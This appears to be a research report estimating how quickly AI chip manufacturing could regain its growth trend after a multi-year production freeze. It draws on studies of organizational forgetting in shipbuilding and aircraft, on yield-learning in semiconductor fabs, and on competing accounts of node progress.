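Finished chip designs could be a larger reserve. If designers kept raising performance per chip at its past rate of about 1.6 times a year during a three-year production halt, the first chips made after the halt would be about four times as powerful as the last ones made before it. That would recover two of the four missing doublings at once. With a one-year restart lag and fourfold yearly growth afterward, the time to regain the trend would fall from 8.8 years to just under six. This estimate is probably optimistic, because part of the past gain came from better nodes and lower-precision arithmetic, and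 designers would have few chances to test their work.

Larger modules would raise the industry's total output far less than they would raise the power of each module, because each one would use more wafers and memory. TSMC makes modules with an area of 5.5 reticles, a reticle being the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and plans 14-reticle modules for 2028. A 14-reticle module would hold about 10 large processor chips and 20 stacks of HBM.

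### What a fast rebound would look like

If this view is right, companies that resumed a familiar process should have regained their old yields much faster than they first reached them. New fabs take one to two years to reach full production, and intact idle plants should have returned to their old output sooner than that. Chipmakers using methods that others had already developed should have progressed faster than the companies that developed them. And industries that stopped and restarted should have grown faster afterward than before, at least until they regained their earlier trend.

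On this view, the AI computing power sold annually would grow by more than a factor of 2.5 a year after the restart. To regain the trend within three years of a three-year halt, the industry would have to fit six years of growth into three. Even with no restart lag, output would have to grow by a factor of 2.5 squared, or about 6.3, every year. If finished designs supplied two doublings at the outset, the required growth would be about fourfold a year.

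On this view, how soon new nodes would arrive depends on whether research continued during the freeze. If it did, A14 and its successors should enter production soon after the restart, either in quick succession or with some skipped. If it stopped, A14 would be delayed by less than the length of the freeze only if engineers could finish it in clearly less than the two years of work that remained.

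## How fast production know-how is lost when work stops

A firm can lose know-how even if no employee forgets anything. Experienced people leave, newcomers replace them, and teams get out of practice at jobs they rarely do. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced the idea of organizational forgetting in a 1990 study of American shipyards during the Second World War.

Their model changes one term in the learning curve. An ordinary learning curve counts every unit the firm has ever made, so a ship from three years ago counts as much as one from last month. Argote and colleagues replaced this total with a stock of experience that shrinks over time:

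E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E(t) is experience at the start of month t, q(t−1) is the previous month's output, and δ is the share of experience the firm keeps from one month to the next. Unit cost depends on E as it did on cumulative output: C = C₁ × E^(−b). If δ is 1, the firm forgets nothing and the formula gives the ordinary learning curve. If δ is 0.95, a ship built a year ago counts a little over half as much toward experience as a new one.

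In this model, a firm with steady output eventually stops improving because it forgets as much each month as it learns. Its experience levels off at q / (1 − δ), which is 20 months' output if δ is 0.95. An output cap should not reduce the AI chip industry's know-how, because production has grown so fast that most of the industry's experience is recent, and that experience would keep rising for some time under a cap.

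### Liberty ships and the L-1011

*Learning and Forgetting in the Jet Fighter Aircraft Industry* (Bongers, 2017) reviews research on the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards built during World War II. Sixteen yards built 2,708 of them, nearly all to the same design, and the labor needed per ship fell by 55 percent between December 1941 and December 1944. Argote and colleagues used data from 13 yards to estimate that a yard would keep only 3.2 percent of its experience after a year, a loss of about 25 percent a month.

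This estimate can't be right for a long stop. The average yard built about 170 ships. If it then closed for three years and lost 25 percent of its experience every month, it would reopen with less than a hundredth of the experience gained from building one ship. According to the formula, it would then be worse at building ships than a yard that had never built any.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) went back to primary records in the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero." The records were detailed enough to control for changes in the mix of ships. A yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more labor, which a researcher who doesn't know about the switch may mistake for forgetting. Bongers also reviews earlier work by Thompson on one yard, which attributed much of the rise in output per worker to more equipment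 and lower quality. That would mean the yard had less know-how to forget.

The physicist César Hidalgo describes Thompson's result differently in a 2025 book, *The Infinite Alphabet*. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Thompson found a loss of 3 to 6 percent a month. Thompson's own summary allows for zero, so it seems safest to treat 3 to 6 percent as the upper part of the range.

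The best-known peacetime evidence comes from the L-1011, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) uses Lockheed's data on the labor hours for each plane and covers 238 of the 250 planes. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours then rose again, peaking at the 181st plane, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. Production had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year in a volatile market.

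An ordinary learning curve can't explain a rise in labor hours. Adding forgetting to the model removed about three-quarters of the unexplained variation, and the best fit was a loss of 4.8 percent of experience a month. The estimate fell to 4 percent when Benkard accounted for the L-1011-500, a shorter version of the plane to which only about 70 percent of earlier experience carried over. At that rate, 61 percent of a firm's experience is left after a year. Efficient firms may choose to produce more, which could distort the result. To isolate the effect of experience, Benkard used outside influences on demand and cost, such as world income and oil prices.

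Some of this forgetting probably came from how Lockheed was organized. Under its union contract, senior workers could move into better jobs when they opened up, and during layoffs they could take the jobs of junior colleagues. One opening could put up to ten people in new positions. Workers also spent up to four weeks on a single assembly, so they rarely repeated some tasks, whereas a fab repeats its steps on thousands of wafers.

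Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski doubt that Lockheed forgot much. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analyzed aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer. According to *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011), the three studied strikes at both companies and found that costs rose slightly just before and after each one, then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had filled in on the production line, which probably kept the company's knowledge fresh.

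Kleiner and colleagues also built a cost model that included strikes, parts shortages and airlines' requests for spare parts from unfinished planes. It closely tracked costs at McDonnell Douglas without including any forgetting. For Lockheed's L-1011, they had to use a stand-in for parts shortages, and forgetting became less important but did not disappear. Benkard had tested for an effect of Lockheed's 1977 strike and found little, but his model had no measure of parts shortages, so the disagreement is mostly about their effect.

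A restarting fab would probably be short of both parts and experienced staff, so it would suffer under either explanation. The parts shortage would end when suppliers recovered, but the firm would have to retrain its workforce itself.

### A three-year stop

If production stops completely, after n months a firm has δⁿ of its old experience, where δ is the share it retains each month. Its unit cost is then δ^(−nb) times the old level, where b is the learning exponent, about 0.32 for a learning rate of 20 percent. A firm that loses 3 percent of its experience a month therefore keeps 0.97³⁶, or 33 percent, after three years, and its unit cost restarts at 0.33^(−0.32), or about 1.4, times the old level.

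| Experience lost per month | Left after one year | Left after three years | Unit cost at restart (old level = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (possible according to Thompson) | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3% (Hidalgo's low figure) | 69% | 33% | 1.4 |
| 4% (Benkard) | 61% | 23% | 1.6 |
| 6% (Hidalgo's high figure) | 48% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 25% (Argote and colleagues) | 3% | 0.003% | 28 |

If the whole increase came from lower yield, a fab where 80 percent of chips had worked would restart with 56 percent working if know-how was lost at 3 percent a month, or 39 percent at 6 percent a month. In the catch-up formula, d would be between half a doubling and one doubling. After a three-year freeze and a one-year restart lag, followed by fourfold yearly growth, this would add 9 to 18 months to the 8.8 years needed to catch up with a trend of 2.5-fold yearly growth. So even fairly rapid forgetting would delay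 recovery much less than the growth missed during the freeze.

The same model also implies that firms would rebuild their experience quickly. If the number of AI chips made had been growing 1.6-fold a year before the freeze, roughly its recent rate, a little over a year of production at the pre-freeze level would restore the lost experience. This holds whether firms forgot 3 percent or 6 percent a month, but it assumes that plants could return to that level immediately, despite their lower yields.

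The table combines forgetting rates from some studies with a learning rate from others, but the two rates are hard to estimate separately. Benkard points out that when production is smooth, the same data may fit a learning rate of 20 percent without forgetting or 25 percent with some forgetting. His own forgetting rates are paired with a learning rate of about 36 percent. With both of his rates, a three-year stop would raise unit cost to 2.5 to 3.2 times its old level, rather than 1.6 to 1.8 times.

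### From slow months to a full stop

The shipyards in these studies were in production, and Lockheed completed at least four planes even in its worst year. The forgetting rates come from how costs changed as output rose and fell. Applying them to a three-year halt requires assuming that a closed plant loses experience at the same steady rate as an operating one.

Know-how might not fade in a halt the way it does in a working plant, where people leave a few at a time. A company might dismiss an entire team in the first month of a halt, or keep everyone on the payroll and lose almost nobody. Most of the loss would then depend on decisions made early in the freeze and on how many people came back at the end. The model also lets experience keep shrinking toward zero, although manuals, machine settings and production records would still exist after three years.

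A study of a car factory gives another reason for caution. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) counted the defects in each of nearly 200,000 cars assembled over a year. When they fitted a forgetting model to weekly data, they estimated that the plant lost 3.5 percent of its experience a week. Daily data gave 1.5 percent a day, which adds up to more than 7 percent over a five-day week. If the rate of forgetting were stable, the two estimates should be about the same. Adding forgetting to the model also barely improved the fit. There were about 6 percent more defects on Mondays than on any other weekday, as one would expect if people forgot over the weekend, but Levitt and colleagues suspect that Mondays have other problems too.

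Researchers have also studied real interruptions, though much shorter ones. Bongers notes that productivity is typically lower just after a restart than before the stop, citing work from as early as 1952. In Charles Bailey's 1989 laboratory study, *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to take apart and reassemble a mechanical device, then came back up to 114 days later. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, which together explained 71 percent of the variation. How fast they had learned made no difference. However, the volunteers worked alone, so they had no colleagues to remind them of what they had forgotten.

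Lockheed twice moved production of its P-3 patrol plane to another site. According to Benkard, the move in the middle of a production run was disastrous, while the one between two runs had little effect. This suggests that a planned break can do less harm than disrupting a running line, although Benkard doesn't mention how long the break was.

### How chip engineers differ from aircraft workers

Benkard distinguishes learning in shipbuilding and aircraft assembly, where workers mostly get faster through repetition, from learning in chipmaking and chemical processing, where engineers study the output and make many small adjustments to the process. An adjustment to a machine setting stays in place even if the engineer who made it resigns.

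By 2000, researchers had documented organizational forgetting in only three industries: aircraft, ships and service franchises. All three relied heavily on labor and had high turnover, and Benkard doubted that forgetting was important in every industry where learning was important. Fabs rely much more on machines, and leading chipmakers keep most of their staff from year to year. TSMC, which employed more than 80,000 people at the end of 2024, has lost only about 3 to 7 percent of its workforce annually in recent years.

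If TSMC lost 5 percent of its staff a year during a three-year freeze, 86 percent would still be there at the end. If know-how left only with people, the company would lose about 0.4 percent of it a month, a tenth of Benkard's rate for Lockheed. At a learning rate of 20 percent, unit cost at restart would be only 5 percent above its old level. Some of those departures would be retirements. With 40-year careers and a workforce spread evenly across ages, 7 or 8 percent of employees would retire in three years. The share would be higher in the older fabs, where the workforce is already aging.

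These figures apply to a company that keeps its workers on the payroll. Layoffs could remove far more know-how, because a firm that starts hiring again often can't get the same workers back, as Benkard notes of the aircraft industry. Where laid-off workers would go depends on the type of freeze. In a production halt, HBM engineers might move to ordinary memory, and packaging engineers might find work on phone chips at the same company. In a full shutdown of the leading edge, many would probably go to fabs that make older chips for cars and appliances. They would still be controlling contamination and tracing defects, so their general skills should survive better than their knowledge of a particular 2 nm process. Engineers who left for software or retired early would be harder to rehire.

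Intel's recent layoffs show that a chipmaker can lose many people and still finish a node. The company announced in August 2024 that it would cut about 15,000 jobs, and it cut thousands more in 2025. It still launched the first processors made on its new 18A node around the beginning of 2026. But the layoffs were much milder than a freeze would be, because Intel chose whom to keep, some of the jobs were outside its fabs, and its production lines never stopped.

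New people can sometimes take over a running process with little loss. The car factory added a second shift seven weeks after the first. The new workers watched the first shift for a week, and from the start they produced slightly fewer defects per car than the first shift did. Absences also had little effect on defects. Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of what the factory had learned was in its equipment and organization rather than in individual workers.

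Training a fab engineer takes much longer than a week. Before its first Arizona fab opened, TSMC sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for a year or more of training in plants that were already running. After a worldwide shutdown, no plants would be running, so the company would have to restart its first lines with people who remembered the work and then train the rest on those lines.

Know-how also carries over less well to a new product. Defects at the car factory jumped when it introduced new versions of the car, even though the workers and the line were the same. Benkard calculates that the first L-1011-500 took about 25 percent more labor than an older version would have at that time. The optimistic case for a fast rebound depends on new chip designs, and perhaps a new node, being ready when a freeze ends. Companies that restarted with those would be making unfamiliar products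 with teams that were out of practice.

### Uninventing nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as equations and diagrams. In a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they add that such knowledge may be impossible to put into words. People acquire it mostly by working with those who already have it. If all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the knowledge would be lost when the last designers died, and anyone who later wanted the weapons would have to reinvent part of the technology.

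They support this with the history of the first atomic bomb. In The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. Physicists assumed that most of the difficulty lay in producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

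Chipmaking involves at least as much detailed engineering as nuclear weapons, so MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument should apply to it in principle. But they claim only a "qualified" uninvention even for nuclear weapons, and they have in mind a period long enough for a generation of designers to retire or die without successors. After a freeze of three or four years, nearly all the chip engineers would still be alive and most would be of working age. Chipmakers might have to retrain some who were out of practice and rehire others who had taken jobs elsewhere.

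Later work on disarmament puts less weight on knowledge alone. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system that also includes materials, institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons. A temporary freeze would leave much of the equivalent system for chips in place. Companies would still exist, customers would still want chips, and people would expect production to resume.

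Chipmakers also write down and automate far more than the bomb's designers could in the 1940s. TSMC copies its recipes from fab to fab, and computers store measurements that engineers can use to trace a defect to a particular tool. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* makes the general point that know-how fades faster when people hold it than when it is built into technology.

The post also gives two reasons not to rely on technology alone: people first have to put the knowledge there, and machines can't respond to new problems on their own. One of its examples is Moses Brown, an American textile producer who acquired a spinning machine modeled on the successful British design. The builders had seen the original but didn't know how to run it, and their copy had flaws. Production got going only after Samuel Slater, who had operated such machines in Britain, arrived and fixed the copy.

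A fab reopening after several idle years could have a milder version of Brown's problem. Its recipes would be intact but tuned to the machines as they were on the last day of production. Some tools would have new parts, others would have drifted out of adjustment, and chemicals might come from different suppliers. Engineers would have to work out why a recipe that used to give good chips no longer did. Years of records to compare against would make this much faster, but the engineers would still need to know how to interpret what they saw.

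### What companies could preserve

Benkard suggests that firms have some control over how fast they lose know-how. They might keep workers they don't currently need, or arrange in advance to rehire those they let go. Halving the monthly loss from 6 to 3 percent would raise the experience left after a three-year stop from 11 to 33 percent of its original level.

A company of TSMC's size could afford to keep its most important people. Paying 10,000 engineers an average of $200,000 a year to stay would cost $2 billion a year, about 3 percent of the $60 billion to $64 billion that TSMC planned in October 2026 to spend on plants and equipment that year. Smaller suppliers have less cash and might need government help. In the strikes that Kleiner and colleagues studied, production recovered quickly after supervisors and managers had stayed and done the work, so a core of engineers and supervisors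 who know the whole process may be more useful than a larger number of people who each know one step. However, pay alone wouldn't keep their skills sharp, and some ambitious engineers would leave a job with nothing to make, whatever the salary.

A pilot line, a small production line for development and practice, would give them something to make. In the forgetting model, it helps surprisingly little. With a loss of 4 percent a month and the same earlier growth in chip numbers, a company running a line at 5 percent of former output would still have 31 percent of its old experience after three years, compared with 23 percent without one. Unit cost would restart at about 1.5 times its old level instead of 1.6. But experience in the model depends only on the number of chips made. A pilot line also lets engineers practice every step, keeps a set of machines in working order, and gives new recruits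 a place to learn. It is therefore probably much more useful than its small output suggests, especially after a full shutdown, when there would be no other line to learn from.

Japan's Ise shrine is an old precedent for practicing on a small scale. Craftsmen replace its buildings every 20 years, partly to pass their techniques on to the next generation, according to a comment under *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. A pilot line for practicing AI chip production would need an exemption from any freeze that banned making the chips, and inspectors would have to check that its output stayed small.

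Documentation costs the least and would best preserve what engineers can put into words, such as which settings they tried, which failed and why they chose the final one. Some of that reasoning never gets into a recipe, and the best time to record it is before a freeze or in its first months, while the people who made the choices can still be asked. Documentation can't replace the experience of recognizing a fault from a faint pattern of defects on a wafer. If a company could afford only one further measure, a small working line with a few hundred experienced engineers would probably save more of its know-how than paying thousands of people to wait at home.

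## How quickly yields would recover

If a fab lost know-how during a freeze, the main effect would be a lower yield. The fab would still produce wafers, but fewer of the chips on them would work. How quickly engineers could restore the yield depends on what raises it and on whether they had mastered the process before the freeze.

### From a failed chip to a changed recipe

*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) distinguishes line yield, the share of wafers that survive the whole process, from die yield, the share of dies (single chips) on those wafers that pass the final tests. A die can fail because a stray particle landed on it or because a step went outside its tolerances, for instance by leaving a film too thick. Out-of-tolerance steps are the more serious problem in new processes, because engineers don't yet understand which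 settings matter.

Engineers raise yields by tracing failures back to their causes. They inspect wafers between steps, and electrical tests at the end show which dies failed and how. The failures often form a pattern, such as a ring of bad dies near the edge of the wafer, which may mean uneven etching. If the bad wafers all went through the same machine, that machine is the likely cause. The engineers then split a batch of wafers, run half with the old setting and half with a new one, and compare them. If the new setting causes fewer defects, they change the recipe and move on to the next largest cause. A wafer can take months to get through an advanced fab, so a full test of one change is slow, though inspections partway through give earlier hints.

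A simple formula links defects to die yield:

Y = exp(−A·D)

Here A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. The formula assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die. A large AI processor is about 8 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², it has 0.8 defects on average, and about 45 percent of dies have none. At 0.2, only about 20 percent have none.

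Actual results are usually better than this. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched. Makers also sell partly defective dies with the bad sections switched off, which works well for AI processors because they consist of many copies of the same few blocks. The last column of the table shows the best case, in which a die can tolerate any one defect, but some defects hit parts of the chip that have no spare.

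| Defects per cm² | Good dies, 1 cm² | Good dies, 8 cm² | Usable dies, 8 cm², if any one defect is tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 4% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 94% |

If a fab restarted with twice its old defect density, yields would therefore fall much more for AI chips than for phone chips. For a 1 cm² die, roughly the size of a phone processor, yield would fall from 90 to 82 percent. For an 8 cm² AI chip, it would fall by more than half, or by about a third if chipmakers could salvage every die with a single defect. The AI chip losses correspond to a d of between 0.6 and 1.2 doublings in the catch-up formula.

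### Volume or engineering

The standard learning curve ties cost, and so yield, to cumulative output. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested this on seven generations of DRAM, the ordinary memory chip that manufacturers also stack to make HBM, using quarterly shipments by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. On average, unit cost fell by 20 percent each time experience doubled. A firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from a chip made by another firm, whether that firm was domestic or foreign.

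Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred each firm's cost from the market price, the firm's market share and an assumption about how strongly buyers react to prices. Anything else that moved prices or market shares could therefore look like a change in cost. For example, a 1986 trade agreement with the United States committed Japan's government to push its chipmakers to produce less. In the model, this looks like a rise of about 25 percent in Japanese costs for two generations of chips, although the agreement did no damage to the fabs.

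The data also can't cleanly separate the effect of experience from that of time. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to drift over time for reasons other than experience, the average learning rate hardly changed, at 18 percent. But the rate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18 percent to 1 percent, and the rate for 4-megabit chips rose from 19 percent to 32 percent. The distinction matters here because time passes during a production halt but experience doesn't grow.

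Hatch and Mowery (1998) concluded in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that yields rise because of deliberate work to improve them, and that the learning curve is not an "incidental byproduct of production volume." Their earlier analysis, which Appleyard and colleagues summarize, used defect densities from fabs in a University of California, Berkeley, study of memory, logic and custom chips. Defects fell faster where managers assigned more engineers to experiments and organized problem-solving.

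A company that had to rely on volume alone to raise yields after a freeze would make a great many bad chips before it made good ones. If yield depends on engineering, the company can speed up the recovery by putting more people on the problem, provided it still has them. This would also strengthen the case for keeping a pilot line running during the freeze.

But the number of experienced engineers is limited. Hatch and Mowery found that a new process draws engineers away from existing processes, which then improve more slowly. After a freeze, chipmakers would need the same engineers to restart their old lines, introduce the chip designs finished during the freeze and perhaps launch a new node.

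They also found that some knowledge is specific to the plant where engineers acquired it, so a company loses some of that knowledge when it moves a process from a development plant to a manufacturing plant. Companies did better when the two plants were close together and had identical equipment. A pilot line would therefore preserve the most knowledge if it were next to the idle fab and used the same machines.

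The size of a pilot line would matter too. Appleyard and colleagues studied two chipmakers under invented names. Supreme Technologies had a small development fab with only one each of several critical machines, so engineers had to wait for results. Multiplex Electronics developed each process in a fab whose weekly wafer output was up to seven times as large, and its engineers found problems there that appear only at commercial volumes. A pilot line with a few machines would keep engineers in practice but wouldn't reveal these problems.

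In the Berkeley data, fabs that started a new process with many defects found it very hard to catch up with those that started with few, especially on the most advanced processes. Appleyard and colleagues also estimated costs for eight processes that made 4-megabit memory chips. Early on, one producer's poor yield roughly doubled its cost per chip compared with the best of the eight. The gaps later narrowed, but some remained after three years.

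Fabs that started badly and stayed behind their rivals are weaker evidence for a lasting delay after a freeze than they seem. They may have been badly run, which would also explain why they stayed behind. A leading fab that reopened after a freeze would be behind its own earlier record, and its engineers would already have solved most of the same problems.

### From one node to the next

Researchers disagree about whether experience with one generation of chips helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful benefit in only two of seven cases, from 4-kilobit to 16-kilobit chips and from 256-kilobit to 1-megabit chips. In the other five, the benefit was negligible or too uncertain to establish. This fits the industry's history, in which seven firms entered the market with the 64-kilobit generation without experience of the previous one, while five left.

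Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, found more carry-over in foundries, the fabs that make chips for other companies. They used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers reported the price they paid for wafers and the foundry's country. The data cover processors and other logic chips but not memory.

Their estimate of the learning rate depends heavily on which kinds of experience count:

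| Experience that counts toward lower cost | Estimated learning rate |
|---|---|
| The foundry's own output on the same technology | 4.5% |
| Also its output on other technologies | 12.4% |
| Also other countries' output on the same technology | 22.3% |

In the full model, a wafer made on a different technology at the same foundry adds 18 percent as much experience as one made on the same technology. A wafer from a foundry in another country adds 14 percent. These shares are small, but they apply to large volumes, so the total effect can be substantial.

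The disagreement matters for new nodes after a freeze. If little experience carries over from one node to the next, a company that had lost some of its skill at 3 nm would be hardly worse off when it started on 1.4 nm, since it would have had to learn the new process almost from scratch anyway. If a lot carries over, the company would also get a worse start on 1.4 nm.

A rough calculation from Goldberg and colleagues' estimates shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose a foundry lost 3 percent of its experience a month during a three-year halt, leaving it with a third, and got no help from other firms. Its first wafers on a new node would cost about 50 percent more than if it had forgotten nothing. The gap would shrink to 16 percent once its output on the new node reached 18 percent of everything it had made on older ones, and to 4 percent once the two were equal. Even with strong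 carry-over, then, the damage would be worst at the start and would fade as the foundry gained experience on the new node. With weak carry-over, there would be almost no gap even at the start.

Neither study settles the matter. Irwin and Klenow's data end in 1992 and cover memory makers, which may differ from foundries. Goldberg and colleagues infer learning from prices and treat all the foundries in a country as a single firm. Their evidence for learning across borders comes largely from countries such as China, which entered each technology later than Taiwan and Japan and charged less from the start. They attribute part of the lower price to lessons from the earlier entrants. They control for wages and constant subsidies, but they can't rule out extra government help in the early years.

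Engineers build new processes partly from old steps, which implies at least some carry-over. According to Appleyard and colleagues, 50 to 55 percent of the steps in a new process were typically new, and the rest came from older processes. Multiplex tried to keep at least 70 percent of its steps and equipment the same from one generation to the next. Familiar steps can still cause trouble when combined with new ones, but they give engineers a head start. For AI processors, which foundries make, the more recent study is probably the better guide. For HBM, Irwin and Klenow's result is closer to the product, though it is more than 30 years old.

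A worldwide halt would also change how firms learn from each other. Normally, a latecomer benefits from what others have already worked out. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that much of this knowledge passes through chip designers and equipment makers such as ASML, which deal with several foundries. If every fab stopped at once, none would produce new lessons for the others. The first to restart would have the hardest time, and the rest could learn from it as long as those designers and equipment makers were still in business.

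### Two ramps in Arizona

Yields can rise faster when the process is already mature, as they did at TSMC's first fab in Arizona. The fab uses a 4 nm process that TSMC had already run in Taiwan for about two years. TSMC told investors that the fab made its first engineering wafers in April 2024 and was in volume production by the fourth quarter, six to nine months later, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. TSMC did not publish the yields.

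Intel planned to start high-volume production of its Panther Lake laptop processors on its new 18A process in Chandler, Arizona, in late 2025, according to the Arizona Technology Council (2025). In November 2026, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan put the yield at 70 percent, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. So Intel needed about a year of volume production to reach that yield, after years of development. Tan also said the yield had been quite bad when he took over in March 2025, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026).

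Progress was uneven. For a time, yields varied a good deal from one 18A wafer to the next, and it was a matter of chance whether a chip worked fully, worked with reduced functions or had to be thrown away (PCWPlus, *Az Intel végre kijavította chipgyártásának egyik nagy hibáját*). Analysts reported in July 2026 that Intel had fixed this (Shilov, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, 2026). In October, Hsiao reported a large cut in the cost of making 18A chips (*Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, 2026). Intel signed its first outside customer in November, for an improved version called 18A-P (Rojas, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, 2026).

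Reported yields can be unreliable or poorly defined. In July, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) repeated a market rumor that 18A yields had reached 85 percent. Four months later, Tan put the figure at 70 percent but did not say what it measured. 凤凰网 assumes that it is the share of dies that pass basic tests, which would include some that are too slow or use too much power to sell at a good price.

Die size matters even more. If 70 percent of 1 cm² dies are good, the formula gives a defect density of about 0.36 per cm². On the same process, only 6 percent of 8 cm² dies would be free of defects. A process that is mature enough for laptop chips can therefore yield far too few working dies for large AI processors.

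TSMC's Arizona fab is also an imperfect guide to a restart. TSMC could draw on fabs in Taiwan that were still running the process, which no company could do after a full shutdown. However, a restarting fab would have its own machines and records, whereas the Arizona fab started with new machines and many new employees. For a mature process, six to nine months from the first wafers after the restart seems a reasonable guess. Before that, engineers would need weeks or months to get idle tools working again.

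### Mature and immature processes

Engineers restarting a mature process know what defect density it can reach, because they have reached it before. They have a recipe that worked and years of records of what went wrong. Multiplex gave every fab receiving a new process a binder with a section on failure patterns, to help engineers trace faults. Such a binder would also help after a freeze.

An immature process has no such target. Some of its problems have no known cause, and others will appear only when production grows. Suppose engineers can halve the defect density every six months. A mature process that restarted at 0.2 defects per cm², twice its old level, would return to 0.1 in six months. A process that stopped during development at 0.8 defects per cm² would need 18 months to reach 0.1, and at the start almost none of its 8 cm² dies would work.

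Intel's next node, 14A, would be in this position if a freeze began at the end of 2026. In July, Intel (2026) reported that defects were falling faster than they had during the development of 18A. The next month, its chief financial officer said that Intel had not seen such progress since its 22 nm node, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. Tom's Hardware points out that inspection tools have changed since 22 nm, so Intel may not be counting the same things as defects. High-volume production was not due until 2028, so if a freeze stopped the research, engineers would return to a process that was improving quickly but had never made a product in volume.

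Introducing a new chip and many new process steps at once could make this worse. Supreme Technologies developed a new memory chip together with a process in which about 90 percent of the steps were new. It expected to have the process running in its development fab in two years but needed about three. Its managers later told Appleyard and colleagues that the company should have first introduced some of the new steps on a smaller version of an existing chip.

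Multiplex had a similar policy. It made the first version of a new design on a process it already knew, and used a largely new process only for a smaller version of a design it already knew. Chipmakers coming out of a freeze could follow the same order by restarting a familiar process with a familiar chip, then adding the new designs, and only then moving to a new node. This would delay some of the benefit of designs finished during the freeze, but engineers wouldn't have to work out whether a fault came from the old machines, the new chip or the new process.

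Fabs that had stayed in practice by making phone chips might have little trouble with yield after a production halt, but HBM and packaging lines would probably struggle. A single bad connection may ruin a stack of many good dies, so small errors can reduce yields badly. In a stack with 12 connections between layers, raising the failure rate of each from 1 to 3 percent would cut the yield from 89 to 69 percent. None of the three studies of learning measures how quickly packaging engineers reduce such errors.

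For a mature process, poor yields at restart would probably reduce chip output substantially in the first year but have little effect on its long-run path. Losing one doubling of output delays the return to trend by about 18 months only if the recovery in yield is part of a fourfold yearly growth in output. If yields instead recovered within six to nine months, on top of the growth from new factories and better designs, output would return to trend almost as soon as if yields had never fallen.

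## Whether node progress depends on time, research or production volume

A fab that has recovered its old yields is only back on the node it was using when the freeze began. How soon newer nodes follow depends on why chip technology improves. Moore's law ties progress to the calendar. Wright's law, another name for the learning curve, ties it to cumulative output. A third account ties it to research effort, so that chips improve as fast as engineers can solve the next set of problems. For decades time, output and research all grew together, so it hardly mattered which account was right. They would stop growing together during a freeze, and the three accounts would then give different forecasts for the rebound.

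### Three accounts of progress

Gordon Moore's observation of 1965 concerned the number of components on a chip, which was doubling at regular intervals. Economists use a more general version, in which the cost of a unit (a transistor, for instance) falls at a constant rate m:

C(t) = C₀ × e^(−mt)

Taken literally, this means that a freeze of F years does no lasting harm, because the years pass anyway and technology is back on trend the day the freeze ends. That can't be right for a full shutdown, but it could be partly true if some improvements come from outside chipmaking, such as better software, materials and measuring instruments.

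Time alone hasn't predicted progress very reliably. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the doubling time lengthened from one year to 18 months and then to two years. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on genomics, points out that chipmakers used Moore's law to plan their research. Some of the trend's regularity must therefore have come from companies working to stay on schedule, which they would stop doing in a freeze. The same paper describes the trend as a series of overlapping S-curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, and someone has to develop its replacement in the meantime.

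Under Wright's law, a complete production halt would stop progress for F years. If the halt covered only AI chips, fabs would still gain experience on leading-edge nodes by making phone and laptop processors. A node halt wouldn't slow progress at all, because fabs would keep adding to cumulative output. If progress depends on research instead, a node halt would stop it, but a production halt wouldn't affect it as long as engineers could continue their research.

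The growing research effort needed to sustain Moore's law supports the research account. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and finds that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the chip industry has fallen by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study. At that rate, the effort needed for the same progress doubles about every ten years.

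If research gets harder because chips have advanced, and not simply because time has passed, a few years without research would leave the next node no harder to reach than before. Progress would depend on accumulated research just as cost depends on accumulated output in Wright's law, so one formula would describe both relationships.

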